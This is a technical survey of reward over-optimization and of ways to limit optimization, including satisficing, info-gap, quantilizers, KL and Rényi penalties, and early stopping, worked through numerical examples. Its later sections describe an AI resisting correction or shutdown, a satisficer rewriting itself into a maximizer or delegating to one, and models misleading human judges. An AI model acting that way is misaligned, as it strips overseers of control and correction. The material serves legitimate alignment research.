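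### A different constant for every prompt

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this property as invariance to additive shifts. Each prompt can have its own shift, because people compare responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) writes the reward as a term that depends on the response plus β ln Z, where Z depends only on the prompt. Subtracting one response's reward from another's cancels β ln Z, so the comparisons contain no information about it. If β ln Z were 8 for an arithmetic question and −3 for a question about grief, a threshold of 5 would pass almost any answer to the first and almost none to the second.

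A maximizer does not need to know the absolute level of reward. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly to be useful for optimization. A correct ranking is enough for best-of-n sampling. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also needs the correct differences between rewards, since they determine how much more often the policy gives one response than another. A satisficer needs the absolute level as well, because it has to judge whether a response's reward meets a fixed threshold.

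### Anchoring the threshold

Designers can supply the level by measuring every score relative to a known baseline. One option is the reference policy's average score on the same prompt, which they can estimate by sampling a few responses. Another is the score of a chosen reference response, which lets them express the threshold as a win rate. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) counts a response as good if people would prefer it to the reference response. The Bradley–Terry formula converts a response's lead over the reference into the probability that people prefer it, so a 75% win rate requires a lead of ln 3, or 1.10 points, and a 90% win rate requires 2.20.

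The two anchors can conflict. Suppose nine in ten of the reference policy's responses score 0 and the rest score −10, for an average of −1. A new response that scores −0.5 beats this average but would win only 44% of comparisons with the reference policy's responses.

The same paper trains the policy on the logarithm of the win probability instead of the raw score. Raising the lead from 0 to 1 then adds 0.38 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01. This works like a soft threshold, because the policy gains little from improving a response that is already almost certain to win.

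Neither anchor establishes that a response is good enough. If all the reference policy's answers to a medical question are wrong, a response could win 75% of comparisons by being slightly less wrong. To set an absolute standard, designers need people to judge individual responses as good or bad. A reward model trained on such labels estimates the probability that a response is good, so a threshold of 80% has a clear meaning.

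### Pessimists need a common scale too

Neither maxmin nor entropic risk uses a threshold, but both depend on the constants when they combine an ensemble's scores. Eisenstein and colleagues noticed this for the minimum, and Hahami and colleagues' formulas imply the same problem for entropic risk.

Suppose one reward model scores responses X and Y at 5 and 4, and another scores them at 0 and 3. The first slightly prefers X and the second strongly prefers Y. Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores leaves its preferences unchanged, but it changes the choice under both pessimistic rules:

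| Rule | X | Y | Choice | X after the shift | Y after the shift | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.5 | 3.5 | Y | 7.5 | 8.5 | Y |
| Lowest score | 0 | 3 | Y | 5 | 4 | X |
| Entropic risk, β = 1 | 0.69 | 3.38 | Y | 5.69 | 4.69 | X |

Designers can remove the arbitrary constants by subtracting each model's score for a shared reference response, but the agent's choice can then depend on which response they use. If the reference is X, both models score X at 0 and Y gets an entropic-risk value of −0.33, so the agent chooses X. If the reference is Y, X gets −2.33 and the agent chooses Y. Because every model gives the reference response a score of 0, a pessimistic agent treats its value as certain and tends to favour it. Designers should therefore pick a reference response that they would be content for the agent to choose. Subtracting the average score of many responses from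 the reference policy avoids giving any single response this advantage.

Unanchored scores can also exaggerate how much an ensemble disagrees. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models with identical settings gave different scores to the same response. That spread may combine real disagreement about quality with harmless differences in the additive constant. Comparing the models' score gaps between pairs of responses would separate the two.

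### Agents that learn the reward as they choose

The experiments closest to robust satisficing on a learned reward use bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks an option and sees a noisy reward. To learn the reward function, the agent fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the reward of every option, including untried ones, and gives a standard deviation for each estimate.

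In the 2023 version by Saday and colleagues, the reward also depends on a context that the agent can't control, such as how much carbohydrate a diabetic patient eats. The agent knows a reference distribution for the context, but the true one may differ. In each round, the agent calculates every option's fragility and picks the least fragile. They compared this agent with maxmin agents that considered shifts in the distribution up to a fixed size.

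In a synthetic test, the experimenters set the threshold at about 65% of the best result expected under the reference distribution, and only one option met it under the true distribution. The satisficer found that option. The maxmin agent found it when given the exact size of the shift, but not when given a third of that size or three times that size. The test favored the satisficer because the experimenters chose a threshold that only the satisficing option could meet. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the maxmin agent could do better when it knew the exact shift, but the satisficer did better when the maxmin agent's figure for the shift was too large or too small.

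Saday and colleagues (2025) tested RS-1, which minimizes fragility, and RS-2, which has the same form as info-gap robustness, against an adversary that shifts the agent's action. The worst-case agent again received either the right limit on the shift or a wrong one, this time half or four times the true value. When the threshold was attainable despite the adversary, RS-2 consistently reached it. RS-1 did not always reach it, but it beat the worst-case agent when that agent had a wrong limit. When the adversary was strong enough to make the threshold unattainable, every agent kept falling short, and RS-G with a power of 2 fell short by the least.

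The insulin test had a similar result. Errors in the carbohydrate figures had a standard deviation of 32 grams, roughly two slices of bread. The worst-case agent did best of all when its limit was right, but both satisficers beat it when the limit was wrong. Their advantage therefore depends on the threshold being easier to choose than the limit, which may not be true for a learned reward.

Both bandit studies explicitly account for errors in the learned reward, but they do so optimistically. The agent calculates fragility from the estimate plus a multiple of the standard deviation, which favors uncertain options. For example, adding one error scale to policy C's estimate raises it to 20. This is sensible in a bandit problem, because the agent tries C, sees a poor reward and corrects its estimate. An agent trained on a fixed set of comparisons never gets that correction, so optimism would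 lead it to the responses that exploit the learned reward. The robustness in these studies protects against shifted actions and contexts, not against errors in the learned reward.

Saday and colleagues also suggest keeping the threshold realistic by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from each estimate and setting the threshold below the highest result. Applying this method to errors in the reward itself would recover maxmin. For policies A, B and C, subtracting 1.2 error scales allows a threshold of up to 3.4. At that threshold, B is the most robust policy, and it is also the maxmin choice at a horizon of 1.2.

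### Satisficing while a model writes

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea of satisficing to a language model without retraining it. The method, SITAlign, maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping another, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. At each step it takes the ten most likely next tokens, estimates how each continuation would score on both rewards, and adjusts the tokens' probabilities. Harmlessness gets extra weight only when the response would otherwise fall below the threshold.

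To choose the threshold, the researchers generated responses with a 7-billion-parameter model, sorted them by harmlessness score, and asked GPT-4 which ones were harmless. The scores ran from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the responses above −12 to be harmless. This ties the score to an outside judgement, which a threshold needs. However, the 90% is an average over many prompts, and if the reward model's constant varies between them, −12 may be strict for one prompt and lax for another. The threshold also applies to the expected score, so a model that is equally likely to write a response scoring −2 or −22 meets it, although half its responses fall far below −12.

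In three tests, the researchers compared SITAlign with a method that maximizes a weighted sum of the two rewards. GPT-4 judged how often each method's responses at least tied with those of a baseline model. On helpfulness, SITAlign beat the weighted sum by 22.3% when the second reward was harmlessness and by about 10% when it was humour. The weighted sum did better on the second reward, so part of SITAlign's advantage comes from requiring less harmlessness. Mathematically, SITAlign's policy also has the form of a policy that maximizes a weighted sum. The threshold determines the weight at each step, so designers don't have to guess the weight and it can vary with the prompt.

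SITAlign treats its learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness as correct. It sets a minimum for the harmlessness score, adds no margin for errors in that score, and still maximizes helpfulness subject to a KL penalty. The SITAlign paper lists reward over-optimization as a question for future work.

### Aiming for a range

An agent can also avoid maximizing any reward at all. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), the agent has several measures of the outcome and must make their expected totals fall inside a set of acceptable totals, called an aspiration. For example, it might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each.

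Suppose there is only one measure, and the agent aims for an expected total of 5. If it takes the action it prefers, its later choices can bring the expected total to anything from 7 to 12; if it takes another action, they can bring it to anything from 0 to 3. The agent takes each action half the time, aiming for 7 after the first and 3 after the second, so the expected total is 5. It repeats this procedure at every later step. Dima and colleagues prove that the procedure always fulfils an aspiration that is feasible at the start.

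Many policies usually fulfil the same aspiration, so the agent can choose among them by other criteria. Dima and colleagues suggest staying close to a default policy, keeping the variance of the total low, and avoiding states from which the agent could make the environment very unpredictable. They advise against maximizing even these safety measures, and suggest that the agent choose actions at random, with higher probability for those that score better on the measures.

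This design assumes that the agent knows how its environment works and that the measures are right, so it does not address errors in the measures. The paper's numerical experiments concern how much computation it takes to find the policy. If a learned reward overstated the true reward by 4, an agent aiming for 5 would get a true reward of 1. The unknown constant is also a problem here. Most of the method gives the same results if designers add a constant to a measure and move the aspiration by the same amount, but they can only do that if they know the constant. Having the agent aim for a total slightly above the reference policy's would avoid this problem.

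### From a target to an error budget

Zhao and colleagues deal with errors directly, using forecasts of outcomes that people can later observe. Their method, conformal robust satisficing, minimizes fragility and measures errors on a scale set by held-out cases. They also prove that a target implies an error budget, so a designer who can name an acceptable result doesn't have to guess how large the errors will be.

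Their smallest example can be read as a firm choosing its output x when the price d is uncertain. Its profit is dx − x²/2, and the forecast price is 1. If the forecast is exact, the best output is 1 and the profit is 0.5. Each unit of error in the price changes profit by x, so the fragility of an output is x itself, provided its estimated profit reaches the target. The firm therefore chooses the smallest output that does:

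| Target profit | Output and fragility | Matching error budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.42 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.32 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The error budget in the last column comes from how fast the lowest possible fragility falls as the firm lowers its profit target. Around a target of 0.32, lowering the target by 0.01 reduces fragility by about 0.0167, and dividing the first number by the second gives an error budget of 0.6. A maxmin firm that considered price errors up to 0.6 would also choose an output of 0.4.

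The firm can then check this budget against its records. If 80% of its past forecasts were wrong by 0.6 or less, a target of 0.32 corresponds to 80% coverage. At 95% confidence, that percentage is accurate to within about 4 points with 1,000 past forecasts and about 14 points with 100. If 80% seems too low, the firm can lower its target.

Coverage of 80% guarantees a profit of at least 0.32 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.08 in 80% of cases. It does not guarantee an 80% chance of reaching the target, because the estimated profit is exactly the target, 0.32, and any price below the forecast leaves the firm short.

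Zhao and colleagues tested forecast-based satisficing on a problem in which a buyer spends a budget on items of uncertain value. They compared it with a satisficer that relied on 40 past cases and had no forecast for the case at hand. As the target approached the best achievable value, the satisficer without a forecast failed more often to find a choice that met it. The forecast-based satisficer usually found one until the target was very strict, and its results were better and steadier. In the same problem, though, a buyer who trusted the forecast did as well on average as one who used maxmin with calibrated sets, because the forecasts were good enough that caution made little difference.

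The method needs held-out cases in which someone eventually observes the truth, but nobody observes the true reward of a chatbot's response. Designers could use a win rate instead, by asking several people to compare each held-out response with a reference response and measuring how far the predicted win rate is from the observed one. With ten people and a true win rate of 75%, chance would move the observed win rate by about 14 points, so the prediction errors would look larger than they are. Designers would also have to repeat the measurement on the trained policy's responses.

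### Info-gap on a language model's reward

No published study appears to have applied info-gap to a language model's learned reward. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) uses a nominal reward and a set of alternatives to it, as info-gap does, but it has no threshold. It maximizes a weighted average of the policy's nominal reward and its worst reward over the set. For policies A, B and C, weighting the two equally at a horizon of 1.2 is the same as maxmin at a horizon of 0.6, and the agent chooses C.

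Researchers could run a first test with little extra work by reusing the reward ensembles and gold models from the over-optimization experiments. They would draw many responses to each prompt, measure each reward model's scores from a common anchor, and set the threshold as a win rate. A response's robustness would be its average lead over the anchor minus the threshold, divided by the spread of the ensemble's scores. With a threshold of 75%, or 1.10 points, a response with a lead of 2 and a spread of 0.5 has a robustness of 1.8. It would rank above a response with a lead of 4 and a spread of 2, which has a robustness of 1.45.

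Dividing by the spread creates a risk that subtracting a penalty does not. The members of a small ensemble will sometimes agree closely by chance. A response with a lead of only 1.3 would get a robustness of 2 if its estimated spread were 0.1, even if its true spread was 0.5, which would give a robustness of 0.4. Among thousands of responses, the agent would tend to pick those whose spread the ensemble had underestimated, so the optimizer's curse would affect the spread estimates as well as the scores. Setting a minimum spread would limit this. With a minimum of 0.3, the response's robustness would fall to 0.67, and the agent would again choose the one with a lead of 2.

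## Which rule holds back optimization?

An info-gap agent has a modest target, but unlike Simon's satisficer, it searches as thoroughly as a maximizer. This matters when a stronger search finds poorly understood options with very high scores.

### A stronger search finds policy D

Suppose further search adds a policy D, with an estimated reward of 40 and an error scale of 25. The next table scores all four policies under the earlier settings: a threshold of 3 for info-gap and fragility, a horizon of 1.2 for maxmin, and a β of 5 for entropic risk. Higher scores are better, except for fragility.

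| Rule | A | B | C | D | Choice without D | Choice with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Info-gap robustness | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.48 | B | D |
| Maxmin | 2.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 10.0 | B | D |
| Entropic risk | 3.9 | 6.1 | 5.6 | −22.5 | B | B |
| Fragility | 1 | 3 | 8 | 25 | A | A |

If the errors reach 2, D's true reward could be as low as −10, while B's would be at least 1. The agent still moves to D under two of the four rules.

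The info-gap agent needs a reward of only 3, so it treats D's other 37 points as room for error. A high learned reward therefore makes an option look safer, even though the optimizer's curse is a reason to be suspicious of it. The maxmin agent deducts 30 points from D to allow for errors of 1.2 scales, which still leaves 10. Entropic risk deducts the square of the error scale divided by 10, or 62.5 points. Fragility does not count how far D exceeds the threshold, so it depends only on D's error scale.

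Some of these results are more sensitive to the chosen numbers than others. With D's estimate fixed at 40, D's error scale must be below 30.5 for the maxmin agent to choose D, below 27.75 for the info-gap agent, below 18.4 for the entropic-risk agent, and below 1 for the fragility rule. The entropic-risk agent also chooses D when β is above about 10, and the fragility rule does when the threshold is above 12.

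With D available, the info-gap agent never has a reason to choose B or C. It picks A for thresholds below 2.5 and D for higher ones. The maxmin agent likewise picks D for horizons below 1.5 and A for larger ones.

D's estimate is 1.6 times its error scale. If the search kept finding policies with larger estimates and error scales in the same ratio, it might reach one with an estimate of 4,000 and an error scale of 2,500. Its robustness would be 1.60 and its worst reward at a horizon of 1.2 would be 1,000, so both agents would prefer it to D. With errors as large as twice the scale, its true reward could be −1,000. An entropic-risk agent would go no further than an error scale of 8, because beyond that point the deduction grows faster than the estimate.

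Entropic risk loses this advantage if estimates rise fast enough. With an estimate of 70, D would beat B despite the deduction of 62.5. The fragility rule depends on a low threshold. If designers set the threshold at 90% of the best estimate, it would be 36, which only D reaches.

### Errors the model leaves out

If the designers put C's error scale at 0.5 when it is really 8, C's robustness becomes 18, its worst reward at a horizon of 1.2 becomes 11.4, its entropic-risk value 11.98 and its fragility 0.5. All four rules then choose C, even with D available. With errors of 2, the designers would expect a true reward of at least 11, but it could be as low as −4.

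Smaller mistakes are enough to make some of the agents switch to C. The entropic-risk agent switches if the designers set its error scale below 7.7, the info-gap agent below 6.1, the maxmin agent below 1.7, and the fragility agent below 1. This order is specific to the example, but each rule takes the error scale as given and cannot correct it.

A reward ensemble can produce such a mistake if its members share most of their errors, but C's scale would shrink from 8 to 0.5 only if they shared 99.6% of the error variance.

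Checking a learned reward more carefully doesn't remove the problem entirely. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, model designers who can guarantee that the learned and true values rarely differ by more than a small tolerance. In their model, the possible states of the world form a continuous range and value changes smoothly between them. They prove that, however strict the guarantee, some learned value function satisfies it and is still highest at the worst state. They build one by adding a very thin spike at that state. Random checks would almost never find the spike, but a powerful optimizer would eventually reach it.

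The simplest example is a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. The agent agrees with people about three settings but gives its highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash. With ten switches there would be 1,024 settings, and a wrong value for one of them, less than 0.1%, could still lead the agent to choose a crash.

Listing everything people care about may not help either. A restaurant agent could value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but give meals so much weight that it sacrifices satisfaction entirely. Cross and colleagues prove only that such value functions exist, and they say the spike is not a natural shape for training to produce. They recommend designs that limit optimization pressure, such as quantilizers.

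### Quantilizers

A quantilizer chooses an action at random from the top fraction of a base distribution, with actions ranked by expected reward. The base distribution might describe how likely a person is to take each action. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* summarizes it.

Suppose the reference policy chooses A 90% of the time, B 9%, C 0.9% and D 0.1%. The top 10% then consists of all its choices of B, C or D. An agent that quantilizes at 10% picks B 90% of the time, C 9% and D 1%. At 1%, it picks C 90% of the time and D 10%.

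A quantilizer at 10% takes each action with at most ten times its probability under the base distribution. So if no action has a negative cost, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most ten times that of the base distribution. For example, if people would take a disastrous action once in 100,000 tries, the quantilizer takes it at most once in 10,000. Taylor proves that no other strategy with the same limit on cost achieves a higher expected reward.

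A quantilizer's designers don't have to know which actions are harmful or how wrong the learned reward might be. Understating C's error scale wouldn't affect a quantilizer, which doesn't use error scales. But if 10% of the reference policy's responses exploit a flaw in the learned reward, and those responses score highest, a quantilizer at 10% will always exploit the flaw. The guarantee still holds, because it allows a tenfold increase, which here is from 10% to 100%.

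MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition can also weaken the guarantee, because an agent that quantilizes ten successive actions at 10% each can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Quantilizing over complete plans keeps the factor at ten, but requires a base distribution over complete plans.

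### KL penalties respond to the size of the score

A KL penalty also keeps an agent near a reference policy, but it allows larger departures for higher scores. With the same reference policy and a penalty coefficient η of 10, the trained policy picks D about 3% of the time. If D's learned reward rose from 40 to 80, the trained policy would pick it 66% of the time. The 10% quantilizer would still pick D 1% of the time, because D was already ranked first.

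*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that the true reward falls further below the ideal as the error in the learned reward grows and the penalty shrinks. Under some conditions, even a strict limit on KL divergence does not contain the effect of these errors.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) identify those conditions. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if learned rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average learned reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

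To see how, suppose the reference policy's responses score above t with probability 1/t³. Another policy behaves in the same way, except that it gives responses scoring above t with probability 10/t. Its average score rises by about 15 whatever value of t it uses, provided t is large:

| Cut-off t | Chance of exceeding t, reference policy | Chance, new policy | KL divergence | Rényi divergence of order 2 |
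|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 11.5 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats | 18.4 nats |

As the extreme responses become rarer, the policy needs fewer of them for the same gain, and the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. If the scores were normally distributed with the same spread, a gain of 15 would require a divergence of 150 nats.

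If the extreme scores come from errors, the true reward can stay the same, since the policy still behaves like the reference policy at least 99% of the time. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", where "catastrophic" means that optimization brings no benefit, not that it necessarily causes a disaster.

More hopefully, they also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the true reward has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. It isn't enough for the errors to average zero at every level of response quality. In one of their counterexamples, the learned reward is exact for very good and very bad responses but has large errors for mediocre ones, so the highest scores go to mediocre responses that it happens to overrate.

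### Picking at random from the acceptable responses

Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for an agent that picks at random among responses whose learned reward exceeds a threshold. They suggest this agent as a model of satisficing. It is a quantilizer whose top fraction is the share of responses that pass. If the errors in the learned reward are sufficiently heavy-tailed, the agent's average true reward returns to that of the reference policy as the threshold rises.

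For example, suppose the true reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learned reward equals the true reward for 99.9% of responses, but is 100 points too high for the other 0.1%, whatever their quality.

| Threshold | Responses that pass | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1.52 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 2.27 |
| 3 | 0.23% | 1.89 |
| 4 | 0.10% | 0.13 |

Most of the responses that pass a threshold of 2 are good, but almost all of those that pass a threshold of 4 do so because of the error. A modest target restrains this agent because it also limits how selective the agent is. An info-gap agent doesn't get this protection from a low threshold, because it goes on to choose the most robust response.

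### Do learned rewards have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The score distributions for sampled responses were mostly close to normal, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points. A policy therefore could not exploit extreme scores in these models at low KL divergence, at least with the sequences that the search found.

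However, light tails did not prevent over-optimization in other experiments. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the decline Gao and colleagues observed came from errors that depend on the true reward, perhaps because the features that earn undeserved reward also make a response worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on learned rewards has worked as well as it has.

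Designers could avoid heavy tails by confining the learned reward to a fixed range, but this sometimes removes information that matters. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would have no reason to consider huge gains or losses outside the range.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, change the penalty instead. They replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence:

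D = [1/(a − 1)] × ln Σ π(y) × [π(y)/π_ref(y)]^(a − 1)

The designers choose the order, a, which is a number above 1. The formula approaches KL divergence as a approaches 1, and a higher order penalizes large increases in a response's probability more heavily. In the table of extreme responses, the order-2 divergence rises from 11.5 to 18.4 nats while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. The order-2 divergence is closely related to the chi-squared penalties used against correlated rewards.

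With a cap on Rényi divergence of order a, the best policy drops every response that scores below some cut-off c and multiplies the probability of each remaining response by a factor proportional to (score − c)^(1/(a − 1)). As a grows, the exponent approaches zero and the factors become equal, so in the limit the policy is a quantilizer. A designer can therefore think of the order as controlling how much a very high score counts, with KL penalties at one end and quantilizers at the other.

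Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the average learned reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails. The class doesn't include power laws such as 1/t³, although at order 2 a finite variance is enough for a bound. They prove a similar bound for best-of-n sampling, which can make a response at most n times as likely. These results limit how much the learned reward can increase, but they don't guarantee any increase in the true reward.

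Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small reward model and evaluated it with a larger one. To create heavy tails, they raised the training scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. Under a KL penalty, the score from the larger reward model rose and then collapsed, but under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10 it generally rose and levelled off.

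The comparison doesn't separate the kind of penalty from its strength. All the runs used the same penalty coefficient, but higher-order Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL divergence, so the runs that used it had stronger penalties for the same change in policy. A fairer test would tune the coefficient for each order. The rewards were also designed to be heavy-tailed, so it's unclear how much the method helps with ordinary reward models.

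### When to stop training

Early stopping limits optimization without changing the reward or adding a penalty. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a stopping point from an assumption about how wrong the learned reward can be. It treats rewards as directions and assumes that the true reward lies within a certain angle of the learned one.

A training step raises a reward if the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. If the true reward may be up to 30 degrees from the learned reward, a step less than 60 degrees from the learned reward is certain to raise the true reward. Early in training, steps can follow the learned reward closely. Later, the policy reaches limits on what it can do, and the steps that still raise the learned reward point further away from it. Training should stop before the angle reaches 60 degrees, because steps beyond that could lower the true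 reward.

This is a maxmin rule for deciding when to stop, and it has maxmin's usual drawback. One more step would lower the true reward in the worst case but raise it for most of the other possible rewards within the angle. The designers also have to know the angle, and underestimating it would make training stop too late.

### Would a satisficer build a maximizer?

An agent that can rewrite itself, or hand its task to another system, might remove its own limits. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong made this argument in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). His satisficer accepts any plan whose expected reward reaches a target. A maximizer with the same reward function will produce at least as much expected reward, so becoming one is a way to reach the target, and it may be easier than working out a complicated plan.

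A reader illustrates the argument with Sally, who wants an expected prize of 9 paperclips from a game show. She gets 8 if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down for 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected prize before the toss is 8.5. She can reach her target only by becoming a maximizer before the toss, because she would then choose the 10 and raise her expected prize to 9.

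The example depends on how Sally satisfices. If she could commit to a complete plan before the toss, she could plan to refuse the 9 without rewriting herself. If paperclips beyond the ninth were worth nothing to her, rewriting herself would bring no benefit, since her expected value would be 8.5 either way. Armstrong replies that an agent who values paperclips this way is already a maximizer with a capped reward. A satisficer whose expected reward already meets the target also has no need to change, though its rule doesn't forbid it.

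Armstrong's conclusion that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers seems too strong as a general claim, but his argument applies well to info-gap. Policy D could be to hand the task to a maximizer, with a high expected reward and very uncertain side effects. At a threshold of 3, the info-gap agent would choose D because it is the most robust option. An agent that uses entropic risk or minimizes fragility would reject D, provided its error scale for D was right.

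MIRI answers the objection differently for quantilizers, arguing that delegating to a maximizer isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize, even if it is a good way to satisfice. If people would delegate once in a million tries, a 1% quantilizer would do so at most once in 10,000. This protection disappears if the base distribution comes from agents that routinely hand work to other systems.

### A theorem about catastrophe

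The strongest argument for limiting optimization is in Marklund and colleagues' March 2026 paper on catastrophe, which considers an agent that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed learned reward over outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two policies. A policy that contains no information about the environment or the true reward is useless but mostly harmless, like a robot that falls over because its neural network is untrained. A policy that draws on detailed knowledge of the environment to optimize a reward unrelated to the true one could rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. They assume that the uninformed policy does much better, and call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen safety threshold between the two policies' performance levels.

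To reach a safety threshold v, the learned reward must contain a minimum amount of information about the true reward:

information ≥ (1/p) × KL(v‖ε)

The KL term compares two coins that land heads with probabilities v and ε, where ε is the average true reward from optimizing the best unrelated reward, plus half its standard deviation. A capable agent aiming for a given outcome has some chance of achieving it, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the highest such average for any outcome.

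If v is 0.5 and ε is one in a million, the KL term is about 9 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designers have to supply 9 billion bits. A comparison between two outcomes conveys at most one bit, so they would need at least 9 billion comparisons.

The factor 1/p arises because designers don't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. Identifying one safe outcome doesn't help if the agent can't reach it, so the learned reward has to rank a long list of alternatives correctly. Marklund and colleagues suggest that this list might contain millions or billions of outcomes for a coding agent that runs an electricity grid.

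The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about the others. But learned rewards are useful because people's judgements generalize from one outcome to others. A second theorem therefore groups outcomes that share the same reward, and p becomes the attainability of the easiest group to reach. If a capable agent could reach some group half the time, the same formula would require only 18 bits.

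Marklund and colleagues expect p to stay small because similar outcomes may be attainable under the same conditions, so that if one is out of reach, the rest of its group are too. This is plausible for outcomes that differ in a few details, but much less so for a broad group such as every future in which the grid works safely. Whether the theorem describes a practical danger therefore depends largely on how widely judgements generalize.

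The theorem can still apply to a pessimistic agent. An entropic-risk agent that marks down each outcome separately maximizes another fixed reward, and that reward contains no more information about the true one than the data it came from, so the theorem covers this agent under the same conditions. A penalty for leaving a reference policy is different because it restricts the agent's choice of policy as well as changing how it scores outcomes.

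The third theorem, Goldilocks' Law, applies to an agent that starts from the best policies available without any information and incurs a KL penalty for departing from them. For any positive amount of information, there is a learned reward and a level of optimization pressure at which the agent does better than its starting point. The only condition is that some of the starting policies may turn out to be better than others.

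An agent with too little capability thus gains nothing, one with too much causes a catastrophe, and one in between can be useful. But the theorem proves only that a suitable level exists, without giving a way to find it or an estimate of the benefit, and it also requires a suitable learned reward. Marklund and colleagues also suggest updating the reward as the agent acts, since their argument against powerful agents applies to a reward that designers fix in advance.

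### The case for a limit on optimization

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization because designers can't know where the useful level ends. Their October 2025 argument has four steps:

1. A trained model never satisfies its objective exactly, because its size, data and training time are all finite.
2. The objective itself is only an approximation of what the developers want.
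3. Under strong optimization, the outcome depends on whether the resulting errors have heavier tails than the true goal. If they do, further optimization may become useless or harmful.
4. Developers can't write down the true goal, so they can't measure those tails or find the breaking point in advance.

They add that an agent optimized for a wide range of goals will tend to resist correction, because being switched off or modified would stop it from achieving them. Crossing the breaking point could then lead to an irreversible loss of control. They propose stopping optimization early, with a safety margin, or limiting the model's capacity so that it cannot optimize beyond a certain point.

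The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third relies on results for particular families of distributions, and Maier and colleagues present harmful optimization as a plausible but unproven default. The size of the error alone doesn't determine whether optimization is harmful, since Kwa and colleagues' theorem shows that true reward can keep rising despite large errors if they are light-tailed and independent.

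The fourth step also makes their own remedy harder to apply, because nobody can tell whether a safety margin is large enough without locating the breaking point. Designers can sometimes find that point during training by asking people to judge new responses and stopping when the judgements get worse. This works for a chatbot whose answers have become too long, but it fails if the model can mislead the judges or if the first clear sign of harm is something nobody can undo.
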